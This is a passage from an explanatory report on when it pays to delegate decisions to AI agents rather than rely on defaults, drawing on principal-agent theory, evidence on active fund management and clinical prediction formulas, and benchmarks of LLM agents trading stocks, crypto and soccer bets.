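| AI's chance of finding the best project | Employee's chance of finding it | Average value to the firm |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 1.00 |
| 25% | 75% | 0.81 |
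| 50% | 50% | 0.75 |
| 75% | 25% | 0.81 |
| 100% | 0% | 1.00 |

In the middle row, the AI succeeds half the time, and the employee succeeds in half of the remaining cases, which gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The firm would do better with no AI than with any imperfect one, even if the AI were free. If the employee's favorite project were worth only 0.8 to the firm, an AI with a 75% chance of success would break even.

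Athey and colleagues conclude that a firm might choose an AI that is less reliable than it could be. A firm that leaves the final decision to the employee might even choose an AI whose recommendations the employee dislikes, because the employee would then work harder to avoid them. Both conclusions hold only if the employee's effort depends strongly on the AI's quality. If it depends only weakly on quality, or if the employee's aims are far enough from the firm's, a better AI always benefits the firm.

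The table is an extreme case because it starts with an employee who never fails when working alone. The model also doesn't count the effort the employee saves as a benefit to the firm. A firm that could move the employee to other work might prefer the AI in the middle row, despite its lower score. But in any arrangement that relies on a person to catch what the AI misses, testing the AI by itself will not show how much less carefully people work once they have it.

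### Unknown and changing bias

The delegation condition requires a value for the agent's bias, b, which a principal rarely knows for an AI agent. Herrmann and colleagues criticize the classic models, including Aghion and Tirole's and Dessein's, for assuming that the principal knows this bias. They instead treat it as another uncertain quantity and average over its possible values.

This uncertainty raises the shop's expected cost, because b² is replaced by its average, which equals the square of the average bias plus the variance of the bias. If b is equally likely to be 0 or 4, the average of b² is 8. The agent then costs $10 a day, so the shop should keep its $9 default, even though it would accept an agent with a known bias of 2. If the manager could test which bias the agent has, the shop would use the unbiased agent at $2 a day and otherwise keep the default, for an average cost of $5.50.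 The test is therefore worth up to $3.50 a day.

In an example from Herrmann and colleagues, unknown bias outweighs an advantage in knowledge. A box is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8. Alice knows nothing more, and would gain 2 on average by opening it. Bob can rule out one of the wrong values before deciding whether to open it. If he shared Alice's aims, she would gain 2.33 on average by letting him decide. But Bob values every result either 4 higher or 3 lower than Alice does, with equal chance, and she doesn't know which. Letting him decide would therefore gain her only 1.92 on average, so she should open the box herself.

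An AI agent's bias may also vary from one kind of decision to another. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, tested OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama on 20 business dilemmas with two options each, and on tasks that required ranking stakeholders' interests. Park compared Llama before and after alignment training and found that the training made it much less able to change its recommendation when the circumstances gave it a legitimate reason to. GPT and Claude were about as rigid or more so. The training also shifted which stakeholders Llama ranked first. Park calls the result "stacked delegation," because a firm that delegates to a commercial model also accepts the vendor's value judgments, which it cannot see directly or renegotiate. These tests measured recommendations in invented scenarios, so they are only indirect evidence about what an agent would do with a real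 budget.

If the principal can recognize the situations in which the bias is large, the solution is to delegate only the others. Say the shop's agent has a bias of 1 crate on nine days out of ten and 5 crates before public holidays. Using it every day costs 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 27 = $5.40 on average. Using it only on ordinary days, and the default before holidays, costs 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 9 = $3.60. (This assumes the default is equally good on both kinds of day.)

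A principal who can change the agent could also pay to reduce its bias. If the shop sets no cap on orders, cutting the bias from 3 crates to 2 would be worth up to $3 a day, because the shop could then replace its $9 default with an agent that costs $6. Partial corrections are less useful when the agent has only two possible actions, since a smaller bias helps only if it changes the choice. In a model of this kind, *Bayesian Persuasion under Bias Management* (Ozbek, 2026) finds that the principal should either leave the bias alone or make the minimal intervention.

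A deeper objection is that an AI system may not have stable aims. Herrmann and colleagues model the agent as maximizing expected utility, with consistent preferences and outcomes weighted by their probability. They accept that this rarely holds in practice, and that a neural network may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, or change its preferences with the context. They reply that the theory still provides a standard for rational delegation that people can adjust to their circumstances. They add that if delegating everything requires near-perfect alignment even when the agent is rational and transparent, an opaque and inconsistent agent can only make the problem harder.

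The second reply supports their warning about universal delegation better than it supports their optimism about narrower delegation. An inconsistent agent might do well on the decisions the principal has seen and badly on similar ones. The shop's condition, however, doesn't require the agent to have any aims. The manager can compare past orders with what would have been best, take the average miss as b and the variance of the misses as s, and apply the condition. The manager does have to assume that the agent will behave the same way on future orders.

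### The value of keeping control

Some people would rather decide for themselves even when an agent would do better. In a laboratory experiment published in 2014, David Owens, Zachary Grossman and Ryan Fackler let participants bet on either themselves or a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. Given their own beliefs about who would be right, participants would have maximized their expected earnings by betting on themselves 56% of the time. They did so 65% of the time, and the average participant gave up 8 to 15% of expected earnings to keep control. The partner was a person, so the figure may differ for an AI agent, but the negotiation study *Choose Your Agent* suggests the same tendency with AI.

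Some savers enjoy choosing investments, and others would lie awake if software did it. Their loss from delegating belongs in the comparison, because the saver is the principal and bears the result. If an agent's net advantage is otherwise $200 a year and the saver would pay $250 a year to stay in charge, the saver should not delegate.

But much of the value of control comes from its effect on results. In the example based on Aghion and Tirole's model, formal authority was worth $4 to a principal who cared only about money. Similarly, a saver may want to stay in charge to stop the agent before a disaster. The estimate of rare serious errors already includes that benefit, so adding it again as a love of control would count it twice.

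How much control a saver loses by switching to an agent also depends on the default. A saver with an index fund already lets the fund's rules choose the stocks, so switching may give up very little control. Someone who currently picks every stock would lose much more, but if they enjoy picking stocks, that is also a reason to avoid the index fund.

In a firm, the person who enjoys control is often a manager, while the owners bear the results. The manager's enjoyment isn't a benefit to the owners, but it can affect what they pay. Aghion and Tirole point out that a firm can pay employees less by giving them authority over matters they care about. By the same reasoning, a firm that hands a manager's decisions to an AI agent may have to raise the manager's pay or risk a resignation. The owners should count that expense as a cost of the agent, but the manager's preference for deciding doesn't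 by itself make the agent a bad choice for the firm.

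## What paid human experts have added over simple rules

Fund management provides the longest record of experts competing with a passive default. Investors have paid managers to choose stocks for about a century, thousands of funds publish their returns, and savers have been able to buy an index fund instead since the 1970s. Because the experts were people, the record isn't evidence of how well an AI agent would do, but it shows how fees can cancel out a real advantage and how ordinary risk-taking can be mistaken for skill for years.

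### Sharpe's arithmetic

In *The Arithmetic of Active Management* (1991), the economist William Sharpe argued that active investors as a group must do worse than passive ones after costs, however talented they are. A passive investor holds every stock in a chosen market, such as the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, in proportion to the stock's total value. Everyone else who holds those stocks is active. The market's return is the average over all the dollars invested in it, and passive investors earn exactly that return before costs. Because the two groups together make up the market, the active dollars must average the same return before costs. Active investors spend more on research and trading, so their average dollar must earn less after costs.

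Suppose a $100 billion market returns 10% and passive investors own $40 billion of it. The market gains $10 billion, of which the passive investors gain $4 billion. The other $6 billion goes to the active investors, who own $60 billion, so they also earn 10%. If passive investing costs 0.1% a year and active investing costs 1%, the passive group keeps 9.9% and the active group keeps 9%.

Sharpe's argument applies only to the average dollar. Some active managers can beat the market if others trail it, and Sharpe accepted that professionals could beat it as a group if amateurs lost enough to them. The argument also doesn't imply that most funds trail the market, since one huge fund's bad year could offset good years at many small ones.

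Sharpe assumed in a footnote that passive investors buy before the period starts and sell after it ends. Pedersen (2018), in *Sharpening the Arithmetic of Active Management*, objected that real passive investors have to trade in between, because companies issue shares, buy them back, and join or leave the index. An investor who bought every listed US stock in 1926 and then did nothing would have held only about 60% of the market ten years later.

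When a company joins the S&P 500, index funds all buy its stock at about the same time, and active investors who already own it can sell to them at a higher price. Pedersen cites an estimate that changes to the index cost S&P 500 investors 0.21 to 0.28% a year, or $42 to $56 on a $20,000 account. The index's return already includes this cost, so even a fund that matches the index exactly bears it.

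Pedersen works for AQR, a firm that sells active management, but the objection is correct. Active investors can be ahead before costs, but only by small amounts, and a manager's 1% fee more than cancels a lead of a quarter of a percentage point.

Some active investing also has to be profitable. In 1980 the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out that if prices reflected all information, nobody could profit from gathering it. People would stop gathering it, and prices would stop reflecting it. Prices therefore have to be wrong by enough for investors to recover the cost of their research. Pedersen adds that if every investor bought a fixed share of each new stock without looking at the price, anyone could sell stock in a worthless company. Index funds depend on other people's research, but a saver benefits from it without paying for it, so this is not a reason for any one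 saver to hire a manager.

### The S&P scorecards

S&P Dow Jones Indices, the company behind the S&P 500, regularly counts how many active funds trail their benchmarks. Among funds that invest in large US companies, 79% trailed the S&P 500 in 2025 and 67% in the first half of 2026, according to *SPIVA U.S. Mid-Year 2026* by Ganti, Flaherty and Didio (2026). Only 38% of emerging-market funds trailed their benchmarks in that half-year. In Japan, more than seven in ten large-company funds beat their benchmark, according to S&P Dow Jones Indices' *SPIVA Japan Scorecard* (2026).

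Although actively managed funds have had some good half-years, Ganti, Edwards and colleagues found no category in which most funds beat their benchmark over 15 years. The 15-year figures below come from their *SPIVA U.S. Scorecard*.

| Share of US-based funds that trailed their benchmark | First half of 2026 | 15 years to the end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Large US companies | 67% | 89.5% |
| Medium-sized US companies | 74% | 87.5% |
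| Small US companies | 69% | 90.7% |
| Emerging markets | 38% | 88.2% |
| Small companies outside the US | 35% | 67.4% |

The rates tend to rise with time partly because costs accumulate faster than luck. Suppose a fund falls short by one percentage point a year on average, and luck typically moves each year's result by five points in either direction. The fund has a 58% chance of trailing after one year and a 78% chance after 15.

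S&P also counts every fund that closes or merges as having trailed the index, even if it was ahead at the time. Only 48% of the large-company funds lasted the full 15 years, and 10.5% of the original group both lasted and beat the index, so about 22% of the survivors beat it. That 22% overstates the success of active management, because funds with poor returns are more likely to close.

S&P earns money by licensing its indices, so it benefits when active funds look bad. Morningstar sells indices too, but its *US Active Passive Barometer* (2026) is a useful check because it compares active funds with actual passive funds, which have costs. It found that 38% of active funds survived 2025 and beat the average passive alternative.

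All these percentages, however, count each fund equally, regardless of its size. In 2025, 82.5% of funds in S&P's "large-cap core" category trailed the S&P 500, which returned 17.9%. According to Ganti's *Measuring the Managers*, the average fund in the category returned 14.3%, but larger funds did better, so the average dollar returned 19.7% and beat the index.

That year was unusual. Swedroe, who recommends index funds, reports in *Active Management's Persistent Failure* that the average dollar in active US stock funds trailed by 1.47 percentage points a year over the 20 years to 2025. On a $20,000 account, that is $294 a year.

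Fees explain only part of the shortfall. In *SPIVA Institutional Scorecard*, Ganti, Di Gioia and Flaherty report on accounts managed for institutions such as pension funds. Before fees, 67% of the accounts invested in large companies trailed the S&P 500 in 2025, and 82% trailed it over ten years. Weighted by account size, their average return over the decade was 13.9% a year, against 14.8% for the index. Managers chose whether to report these returns, which probably makes the accounts look better than they were.

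Other evidence on institutions is more favorable. Pedersen cites a 2016 study by Joseph Gerakos, Juhani Linnainmaa and Adair Morse, in which institutional managers beat their benchmarks by 0.86 percentage points a year before fees and 0.42 after. That study covered an earlier period and many kinds of assets, so S&P's result for large US companies doesn't refute it.

Most bond mutual funds beat their benchmarks over ten years before fees, but many charged more than that advantage was worth. The share that trailed their benchmarks rose from 38% before fees to 73% after. Some of the advantage may have come from lending to riskier borrowers than the benchmark included, and investors could have bought that exposure cheaply.

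### Luck, skill and style

If winning funds are skilled, they should keep winning. Of the large-company funds in the top half of their group in 2021, 4.5% stayed there in each of the next four years, compared with the 6.25% expected by chance, according to *U.S. Persistence Scorecard* by Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues. But of the funds in the top half in 2023, 49% stayed there for the next two years, nearly double the 25% expected by chance.

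Changes in which investing styles do well could produce both results. Among funds that invest in small US companies, 58% of those in the top quarter from 2015 to 2020 fell to the bottom quarter over the next five years, and fewer than 3% stayed at the top. If the rankings had been pure luck, the former winners would have been spread about evenly across the four quarters. The reversal suggests that the winners shared an exposure, perhaps to fast-growing companies, that paid off and then stopped.

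Eugene Fama and Kenneth French used a more careful test in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns* (2010). They checked whether more funds had impressive records than luck would produce. Among 3,000 unskilled funds, about 70 would have a t-statistic above 2 by luck, so finding some records that good doesn't prove skill.

Fama and French estimated the alpha of each of more than 3,000 US stock funds from 1984 to 2006, then subtracted it from the fund's returns. This gave them an artificial history in which every fund's true alpha was zero but returns were as variable as before. They drew months at random from this history to create 10,000 alternative histories, and compared the range of the alphas' t-statistics in these histories with the range in the real data.

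After fees, the real funds did worse at almost every rank than they would have if every manager had just enough skill to cover costs. The average dollar invested trailed by about one percentage point a year. When Fama and French added the fees back, the best funds did better and the worst did worse than luck could explain. The results are consistent with managers' true alphas having a standard deviation of about 1.25 percentage points, so that about one manager in six adds more than 1.25 points a year before fees. Some managers are skilled, but few have enough skill to cover their costs, and identifying one of them from returns alone can take decades.

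### Who keeps the gain

Even investors who find a skilled manager may not benefit from the manager's skill. In a model that Jonathan Berk and Richard Green published in 2004, investors judge managers by their past returns and move money to those who have done well. A manager has only so many good ideas, and bigger trades move prices further against the fund, so returns fall as the fund grows. Investors keep adding money until they expect to do no better than in an index fund after fees.

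Suppose a manager with a tiny fund can beat the index by five percentage points a year before fees, and this lead shrinks by one point for every $100 million in the fund. The fee is 1%. At $200 million, the lead is three points, so investors keep two points after the fee, or $4 million a year. That return attracts more money. At $400 million, the lead is one point, which equals the fee, so the manager earns $4 million a year and investors do only as well as they would have in an index fund.

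In Berk and Green's model, past returns don't predict future ones even though skill is real and lasting. Weak persistence, which Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues treat as evidence of luck, is thus also consistent with skill. Berk and Jules van Binsbergen therefore measured skill in dollars, multiplying a fund's lead before fees by its size. They estimated in 2015 that the average fund added about $3.2 million a year. The model also predicts that investors will break even after fees, but Fama and French found that they lost about a percentage point a year, which suggests that many investors are slow to leave managers who don't earn their fees.

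AI agents could leave more of the gain with the principal than human experts do. A good fund manager is hard to copy, but a supplier can run the same AI model for any number of customers. If several suppliers offer equally good agents, none can charge much more than its costs. The stock-ordering firm's agent was worth $2,000 a year after subtracting the costs of oversight and serious errors, and the supplier charged all $2,000 for it. If a rival sold an equally good agent for $500 a year, the firm could keep $1,500, less any cost of switching.

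Competition among suppliers can make agents cheap, but that is not enough if customers' gains come at each other's expense. One shop's accurate milk orders do not make a distant shop's orders worse. But if thousands of savers use similar trading agents to look for the same underpriced stocks, their purchases will raise the prices until little advantage is left. Shops that compete for the same customers are somewhere in between. If they all save money with agents, they may have to cut prices and pass the gain to their customers. A shop that kept its old rule would then have to match the lower prices without the savings, so the agent could be worth using even if it did not raise any shop's profits.

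### Norway's oil fund

Norway saves its oil revenue in the Government Pension Fund Global, one of the world's largest investment funds. The finance ministry sets a benchmark of stock and bond indices, and the central bank's managers may depart from it within limits. In 2008 the fund lost 23.3%, 3.4 percentage points worse than the benchmark. The ministry asked three finance professors, Andrew Ang, William Goetzmann and Stephen Schaefer, to review whether this active management was worthwhile.

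Their 2009 report studied the fund's active return, meaning its return minus the benchmark's, from 1998 to September 2009. They compared it with the returns to well-known risks, such as holding small companies, lending to weaker borrowers, owning assets that are hard to sell, and in effect selling insurance against market turmoil. These common exposures explained about 70% of the variation in the active return. (That does not mean they earned 70% of the profit, only that the active return mostly rose and fell with them.)

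Many of these risks pay a little in most years and lose a lot in a crisis. A manager who gains half a percentage point in each of nine years and loses 4.5 points in the tenth has added nothing, but would have looked skilled for nine years. The fund beat its benchmark by 4.1 points in 2009, but this recovery was no better evidence of skill, because the same kinds of assets had rebounded.

Ang and colleagues objected to how the fund had taken on these risks, not to the risks themselves. A fund that never has to sell in a crisis can bear them and collect the reward. But the exposures had built up through many managers' separate decisions, so nobody had deliberately chosen the total and the public was unprepared for the loss. They recommended choosing the exposures openly, building them into the benchmark, and judging managers on what they added beyond it. In terms of the net-advantage test,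 that benchmark was the default the fund should have been comparing its managers with.

Norway kept active management but gave the managers less discretion. The government limited the fund's expected deviation from its benchmark to a standard deviation of 1 percentage point a year, down from 1.5. The central bank simplified its bond investments and later built an internal reference portfolio with some deliberate exposures. The ministry did not put those exposures into its own benchmark, so it adopted only part of the professors' main recommendation.

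### Formulas and clinicians

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared clinicians' judgments with statistical formulas in predicting outcomes such as success in training or a return to crime. The formulas did at least as well in all but one. One might have expected experts to have a larger advantage over simple rules here than in markets, because a doctor's correct diagnosis doesn't make the next one harder.

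A 2000 meta-analysis by William Grove and colleagues combined 136 such studies and found that the formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. The formulas were substantially better in 33 to 47% of the studies, depending on the method of analysis, and clinicians were substantially better in 6 to 16%. More experienced clinicians did no better against the formulas, and clinicians did relatively worse when the evidence included an interview. A 2006 meta-analysis of mental health studies by Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues found that formulas were about 13% more accurate, a small effect by the usual standards (0.12 standard deviations). But a formula costs almost nothing to use, so it can be the better choice even when it is no more accurate.

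The formula can also be crude. In a 1979 paper, Robyn Dawes described graduate admissions in the University of Oregon's psychology department. The admissions committee's ratings had a correlation of only 0.19 with faculty ratings of the same students years later, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is useless. Weighting applicants' grades, test scores and undergraduate college equally produced a correlation of 0.48. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the committee, because it had admitted only applicants it rated highly, which left little variation in its ratings. Still, equal weights avoid estimation errors, as they do in investing. Experts remained useful for knowing which three facts to include.

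Meehl's best-known exception is the "broken leg." A formula may correctly predict that a man goes to the movies every Friday, but anyone who knows that he broke his leg on Thursday can make a better prediction. In most of the few studies in which clinicians beat the formula, they had information that it lacked. But people see such exceptions too often. Dawes, David Faust and Meehl argued in 1989 that clinicians who are free to override a formula are generally less accurate than the formula alone.

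The psychologist Robert Holt, an early critic, objected that many of the studies were unfair because they asked clinicians for predictions they rarely made in practice, using data they had not chosen. A formula developed at one hospital may also work less well at another. And besides predicting outcomes, clinicians have to decide what to ask and how to treat the patient. These objections are good reasons not to replace clinicians with formulas altogether, but they don't show that clinicians are better at combining the same facts into a prediction.

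### Conditions that favor experts

Experts do best when their work has regular patterns and they quickly learn whether they were right. Daniel Kahneman, a critic of expert intuition, and Gary Klein, a defender of it, agreed on these two conditions in 2009. Hurricane forecasting meets both, but a psychologist who predicts whether a patient will be violent within five years may never learn whether the prediction was right.

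Competition can cancel these advantages. Fund managers get daily feedback and have plenty of information, but so do the people they trade against. The evidence is mixed for the common belief among investors that managers do better in markets that fewer people study. Most emerging-market funds trailed their benchmarks over 15 years, despite their good half-year in 2026. The best case is small companies outside the US. According to Swedroe, the average dollar in active funds there beat the benchmark by 0.27 percentage points a year over the 20 years to 2025, although 85% of the funds trailed it.

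An expert also has to find decisive facts often enough to justify the price. Suppose an insurer uses a formula to decide claims and could pay a specialist $50 to review each one. In one claim out of 50, the specialist notices something the formula missed, which saves $3,000, or $60 per claim on average. In another claim out of 50, the specialist wrongly overrides the formula and loses $1,000, or $20 per claim. A review is therefore worth $40 on average, less than its $50 price, so the insurer should use the formula alone. If a free screening test could pick out half the claims without missing any of the important ones, the specialist could review only those. Even with as many wrong overrides, the insurer would spend $25 per claim, averaged over all claims, to gain $40.

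## How AI agents have done against defaults in markets and a shop

The methods used to separate fund managers' skill from luck and risk-taking work equally well on AI agents. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) applied them to six small and mid-size language models and found no measurable skill at picking stocks. Agents have come closer to matching their default in sports forecasting. One agent that runs a small shop has gone from losses to profits, though a profit doesn't show that using the agent was the best way to run the shop.

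### Six models in three stock markets

Wang's test, rta-bench-1, replays three periods of the US stock market: a rise from January to November 2026, the long fall of 2022, and the crash and rebound of 2020. Its design keeps out the kind of future information that may have inflated JPMorgan's backtests. An agent starts each period with $100,000 and can hold up to ten stocks from a list of 56 large companies. Every fifth trading day, it receives recent prices, headlines and details of its holdings, and replies with orders, which go through at the next morning's opening price with realistic trading costs. The agent can't borrow or bet against a stock, but it can keep any amount in cash, which earns interest.

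The study covers 91 runs, some with real company names and dates and some with these hidden. The table gives average returns for the runs with hidden names, after trading costs but before the price of the AI model.

| Return | 2026 rise | 2022 fall | 2020 crash and rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna (6 runs per period) | 7.8% | −3.7% | 0.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (4 runs) | 6.3% | −8.4% | 13.7% |
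| Claude Haiku 4.5 (1 run) | 7.2% | −5.3% | 16.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (1 run) | 8.1% | 0.4% | 25.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (1 run) | 2.4% | 1.4% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B (3 runs) | −0.6% | −1.6% | 10.6% |
| S&P 500 index fund | 12.1% | −18.6% | 17.2% |
| Trend-following rule | 19.0% | −5.9% | 67.4% |
| Equal split among the 56 stocks | 11.4% | −12.4% | 40.1% |

In 2026 no model averaged more than 8.1%, while the index fund returned 12.1%. On a $20,000 account, even the best model would have earned $800 less than the fund. In 2022 every model lost less than the fund, and in 2020 only Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat it.

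Much of this pattern comes from how much cash the agents held. On an average day, they had 57% of their money in stocks in 2026, 44% in 2022 and 49% in 2020. A saver who kept those percentages in the index fund would have returned about 6.9% in 2026, −8.2% in 2022 and 8.4% in 2020, before interest on the cash. The agents' runs averaged 5.5%, −4.0% and 8.9%. They were clearly ahead only in 2022, partly because they avoided fast-growing companies, whose stocks fell especially far that year.

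The index fund is the fairest of the three defaults to compare agents with. The trend-following rule, which buys a stock when its recent average price rises above its longer-run average, beat every model in 2026 and 2020, and Wang recommends comparing agents with it. But it was one of five textbook rules in the study, and a saver choosing a rule in January would not have known which one would win. The other four rules returned between −6.5% and 4.9% in 2026, each less than four of the six models did. The equal split benefits from hindsight, because its 56 companies are on the list for being large today, and nobody in 2020 could have known which companies would be. This also helped the agents, which chose from the same list.

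To separate skill from exposure, Wang estimated how much of each run's return came from the overall market, small companies, growth companies and recent winners. In the median run, these exposures accounted for 78% of the return. No run had a statistically significant alpha, the return left after accounting for these exposures. This is weak evidence on its own because a single run's alpha typically had a standard error of 7.2 percentage points a year, so an agent that truly added five points a year would usually have gone undetected. The average alpha across all 91 runs is more informative. It was −2.3 points a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7 to 0.1, so these models are unlikely to have had much skill as a group.

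Another check compared the agents' 9,101 trades with 1,000 random versions, each of which swapped the stock in every trade for a random one from the same sector on the same day. Runs with no skill would rank at the 50th percentile of these versions on average, and the agents' runs ranked at the 54th. Seven of the 91 runs were in the top 5% and six were in the bottom 5%, while luck would put four or five at each end. The stocks that the agents sold beat the index fund by 0.32% over the next five days, so the agents tended to sell too early.

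Luck also makes the models hard to rank. Two runs of the same model in the same period, differing only in random seed, ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The best and worst models in 2026 were only 8.7 points apart, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's 25.4% in 2020 comes from a single run.

The agents' timing was worst in the 2020 crash. At the market's peak on February 19, they had 69% of their money in stocks. The market then lost about a third of its value by March 23. That alone would have reduced their share in stocks to about 60%, but the agents also sold most of their stocks on the way down, which left them with 14%. At the end of June, after most of the rebound, their share was still only 42%. An investment left in the index fund reached a new high by August.

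The agents were more reliable at following a rule. In a separate experiment with nine stocks and index funds, Wang told GPT-5.6 Luna to keep at least 30% in cash whenever the market readings were uncertain or negative. In all six comparisons, the agent held less in stocks with the rule than without it, by an average of 30.3 percentage points. Its portfolio's largest fall from a peak was also 9.4 points smaller on average. The rule did not measurably change the agent's return, and no rule in the experiment improved its choice of stocks.

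Wang concludes that such agents are useful for carrying out a plan their owner already trusts. This makes sense for a plan that requires reading and interpretation. But a saver who just wants to keep 30% in cash can do so without paying for an agent.

The six models in the study had one general prompt, public information about very large companies, and no research tools. An agent with private data or a faster news feed might do better.

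### Two fleets of trading agents

*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes two groups of agents that customers set up on platforms run by DX Research Group (DXRG). The first group used the Qwen3-235B model and traded for 21 days in February and March 2026. Customers put real money into 3,505 accounts, and the agents traded 12 memecoins, cryptocurrency tokens that people buy mainly to speculate. Only 16.2% of the accounts ended in profit, and the median account ended with about half its starting value. Most customers would have done better with the simplest default, leaving their deposit alone.

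But conditions were harsh, because the platform charged 2.3% on every trade and periodically eliminated the weakest token. An agent that moved its whole account into a token and back ten times would have lost 37% to fees alone (1 − 0.977²⁰ = 0.37). The median also overstates the total loss, since customers withdrew 92% as much cryptocurrency as they had deposited. This suggests that larger accounts did better than small ones.

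The second fleet traded from June to August 2026, mostly in simulated accounts at real prices. Between 500 and 599 agents took part, and most of the active ones used the model qwen3.7-plus. They traded perpetual futures, contracts that let a trader bet on an asset's price with borrowed money. Barton and colleagues compared the agents with a sample of retail traders on the same exchange. Over four days in August, the agents made money on 41% of 353 completed trades, while the retail traders made money on 50% of 16,009. Over a week, 15% of the active agents were ahead, compared with 53% of the retail accounts.

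Retail traders are not a passive default, and a few days is a short test. The agents also bet on rising prices in about 78% of their trades, compared with about 60% for the retail traders, so falling prices would have hurt the agents more. But the simulation favored the agents by leaving out some costs of real trading. By late July the fleet had lost $217,000, and it would have lost $148,000 even without fees, so fees were not the main reason for the losses.

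Customers of both fleets could describe a strategy in words and set five sliders, including one for risk and one for trading frequency. The sliders and the surrounding software influenced the agents more than the written strategies did. In the second fleet, each step up on the risk slider was associated with about 0.4 more leverage. (Leverage of 5 means that a trader controls $5 of an asset for every $1 put up.) Market conditions had almost no effect on leverage. The median was 5 for both the calmest sixth of trades and the most volatile sixth, where prices moved 5.7 times as much.

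Constant leverage made the agent's risk uneven. A typical hourly price move was 0.31% in the calmest group and 1.75% in the wildest. If hourly moves are independent, a typical daily move is √24, or 4.9, times as large, so 1.5% and 8.6%. With leverage of 5, the typical daily gain or loss would be 7.5% of the money put up in the calmest group and 43% in the wildest. To take the same risk in both, the agent would have had to cut its leverage in the wildest group from 5 to about 0.9.

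Settings can influence an agent more than written instructions can, because the software applies them to every decision, while a written strategy is only part of a long prompt that the model reinterprets each time. DXRG tried to control risk by instructing the model to calculate how close each trade was to liquidation, when the exchange forcibly closes a losing position. The model's output included the figure in 45% of trades, but its position sizes did not change. An automatic exit after a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have improved the average result by 0.39 percentage points per trade, mostly by preventing liquidations, but the fleet still would not have made a profit.

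The information shown in the prompt also affected which assets agents chose. Each prompt listed the three assets that had risen most. Agents chose the third-ranked asset 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was in a nearly identical position but was not listed.

Settings did not always outweigh written strategies. Agents followed a written strategy closely when it specified an amount of leverage, and in the second fleet written strategies often overrode the slider for trading frequency. Customers who chose risky settings may also have differed from others in ways that affected their results. The evidence therefore supports only the conclusion that exact numbers and automatic limits control an agent better than general descriptions do.

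### Betting against the odds

The passive default for someone with money to bet is not to bet. An agent beats that default only if it makes a profit after the bookmaker's margin. If two outcomes are equally likely, fair odds would pay back $2 on a winning $1 bet, while odds with a 5.3% margin pay back $1.90. At those odds, a person who bets at random loses 5 cents per dollar on average, and a bettor has to win 52.6% of bets to break even.

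*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with this margin in a simulation of the 2023–24 English Premier League soccer season. Each agent received detailed historical data, wrote its own forecasting software and placed bets over 120 match days. It had to bet at least once a day, but could bet pennies. Each model played the season five times.

| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run |
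|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | 34.1% | −32.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | 21.5% | −44.7% |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | 33.7% | −100% |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% |

Every model lost money on average. Only three of the 25 runs made a profit, and six lost everything, even though the season's results were probably in the models' training data.

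Losses this large require more than poor forecasts. The Kelly criterion, which gives the benchmark its name, is a formula for the fraction of one's money to bet:

f = (rp − (1 − p)) ÷ r,

where p is the chance of winning and r is the profit per dollar if the bet wins. It maximizes long-run growth if p is correct. Suppose an agent can bet at $1.90, so r is 0.9, and it gives a bet a 60% chance of winning when the true chance is 50%. The formula tells it to stake (0.54 − 0.40) ÷ 0.9 = 15.6% of its money. After 50 wins and 50 losses at that rate, it would have 15% of its money left. If it had staked a quarter of that fraction each time, as cautious bettors do, it would have kept 77%.

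The models' forecasts were less accurate than the odds, so they often bet on advantages that did not exist. Some also managed their money badly. In one run, Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct version of the Kelly formula, never used it, and ended by accidentally betting 98% of its remaining money on a single match. In a more sensible run, GPT-5.4 concluded that it had no advantage and cut its bets to pennies for the rest of the season, which in effect returned it to the default.

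A human specialist with a week to prepare made 5.1%, but on only 39 bets. By the specialist's own estimates, the strategy had a 38% chance of losing money, so one season isn't enough to show that the human had an advantage either. Dixon–Coles, a standard forecasting formula from the 1990s, lost 15.4%. A GPT-5.4 run cost about $2,000, so an agent with a $100,000 bankroll would have to make 2% to break even.

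In summer 2026, researchers asked newer models to forecast World Cup matches before kickoff, so the models could not have memorized the results. *WorldCup Arena* (Wang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, and the similarly named *WorldCupArena* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 systems. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026) also gave four AI assistants virtual money to bet. *Information Specialization and Constrained Synthesis in Multi-Agent LLM Forecasting* (Varghese, Bickmann and Sandmann, 2026) assigned Gemini 3.1 Pro separate roles, such as analyzing statistics or reading team news, and covered the last 56 of the 104 matches.

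| Study | Measure | AI | Betting odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Bian and colleagues (104 matches) | Correct results, average of six models | 63.9% | 64.4% |
| Wang, Bian and colleagues (104 matches) | Correct results, best model | 66.3% | 64.4% |
| Wang, Gui and colleagues (number of matches varies) | Correct results, best system | 70.7% | 68.3% or 65.4%, depending on the source |
| Ding and colleagues (104 matches) | Brier score, best agent (lower is better) | 0.4705 | 0.4688 |
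| Varghese and colleagues (56 matches) | Weighted score, news agent (higher is better) | 1.066 | 1.033 |
| Varghese and colleagues (56 matches) | Exact scores, news agent | 7 | 11 |

The Brier score adds the squared errors in the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. A forecast of 60%, 25% and 15% scores 0.4² + 0.25² + 0.15² = 0.245 if the team wins, while a forecast of one-third for each outcome always scores 0.667. The best agent in Ding and colleagues' study had a skill score of 0.29 against equal chances and −0.004 against the odds, so its forecasts were much better than equal chances but slightly worse than the odds.

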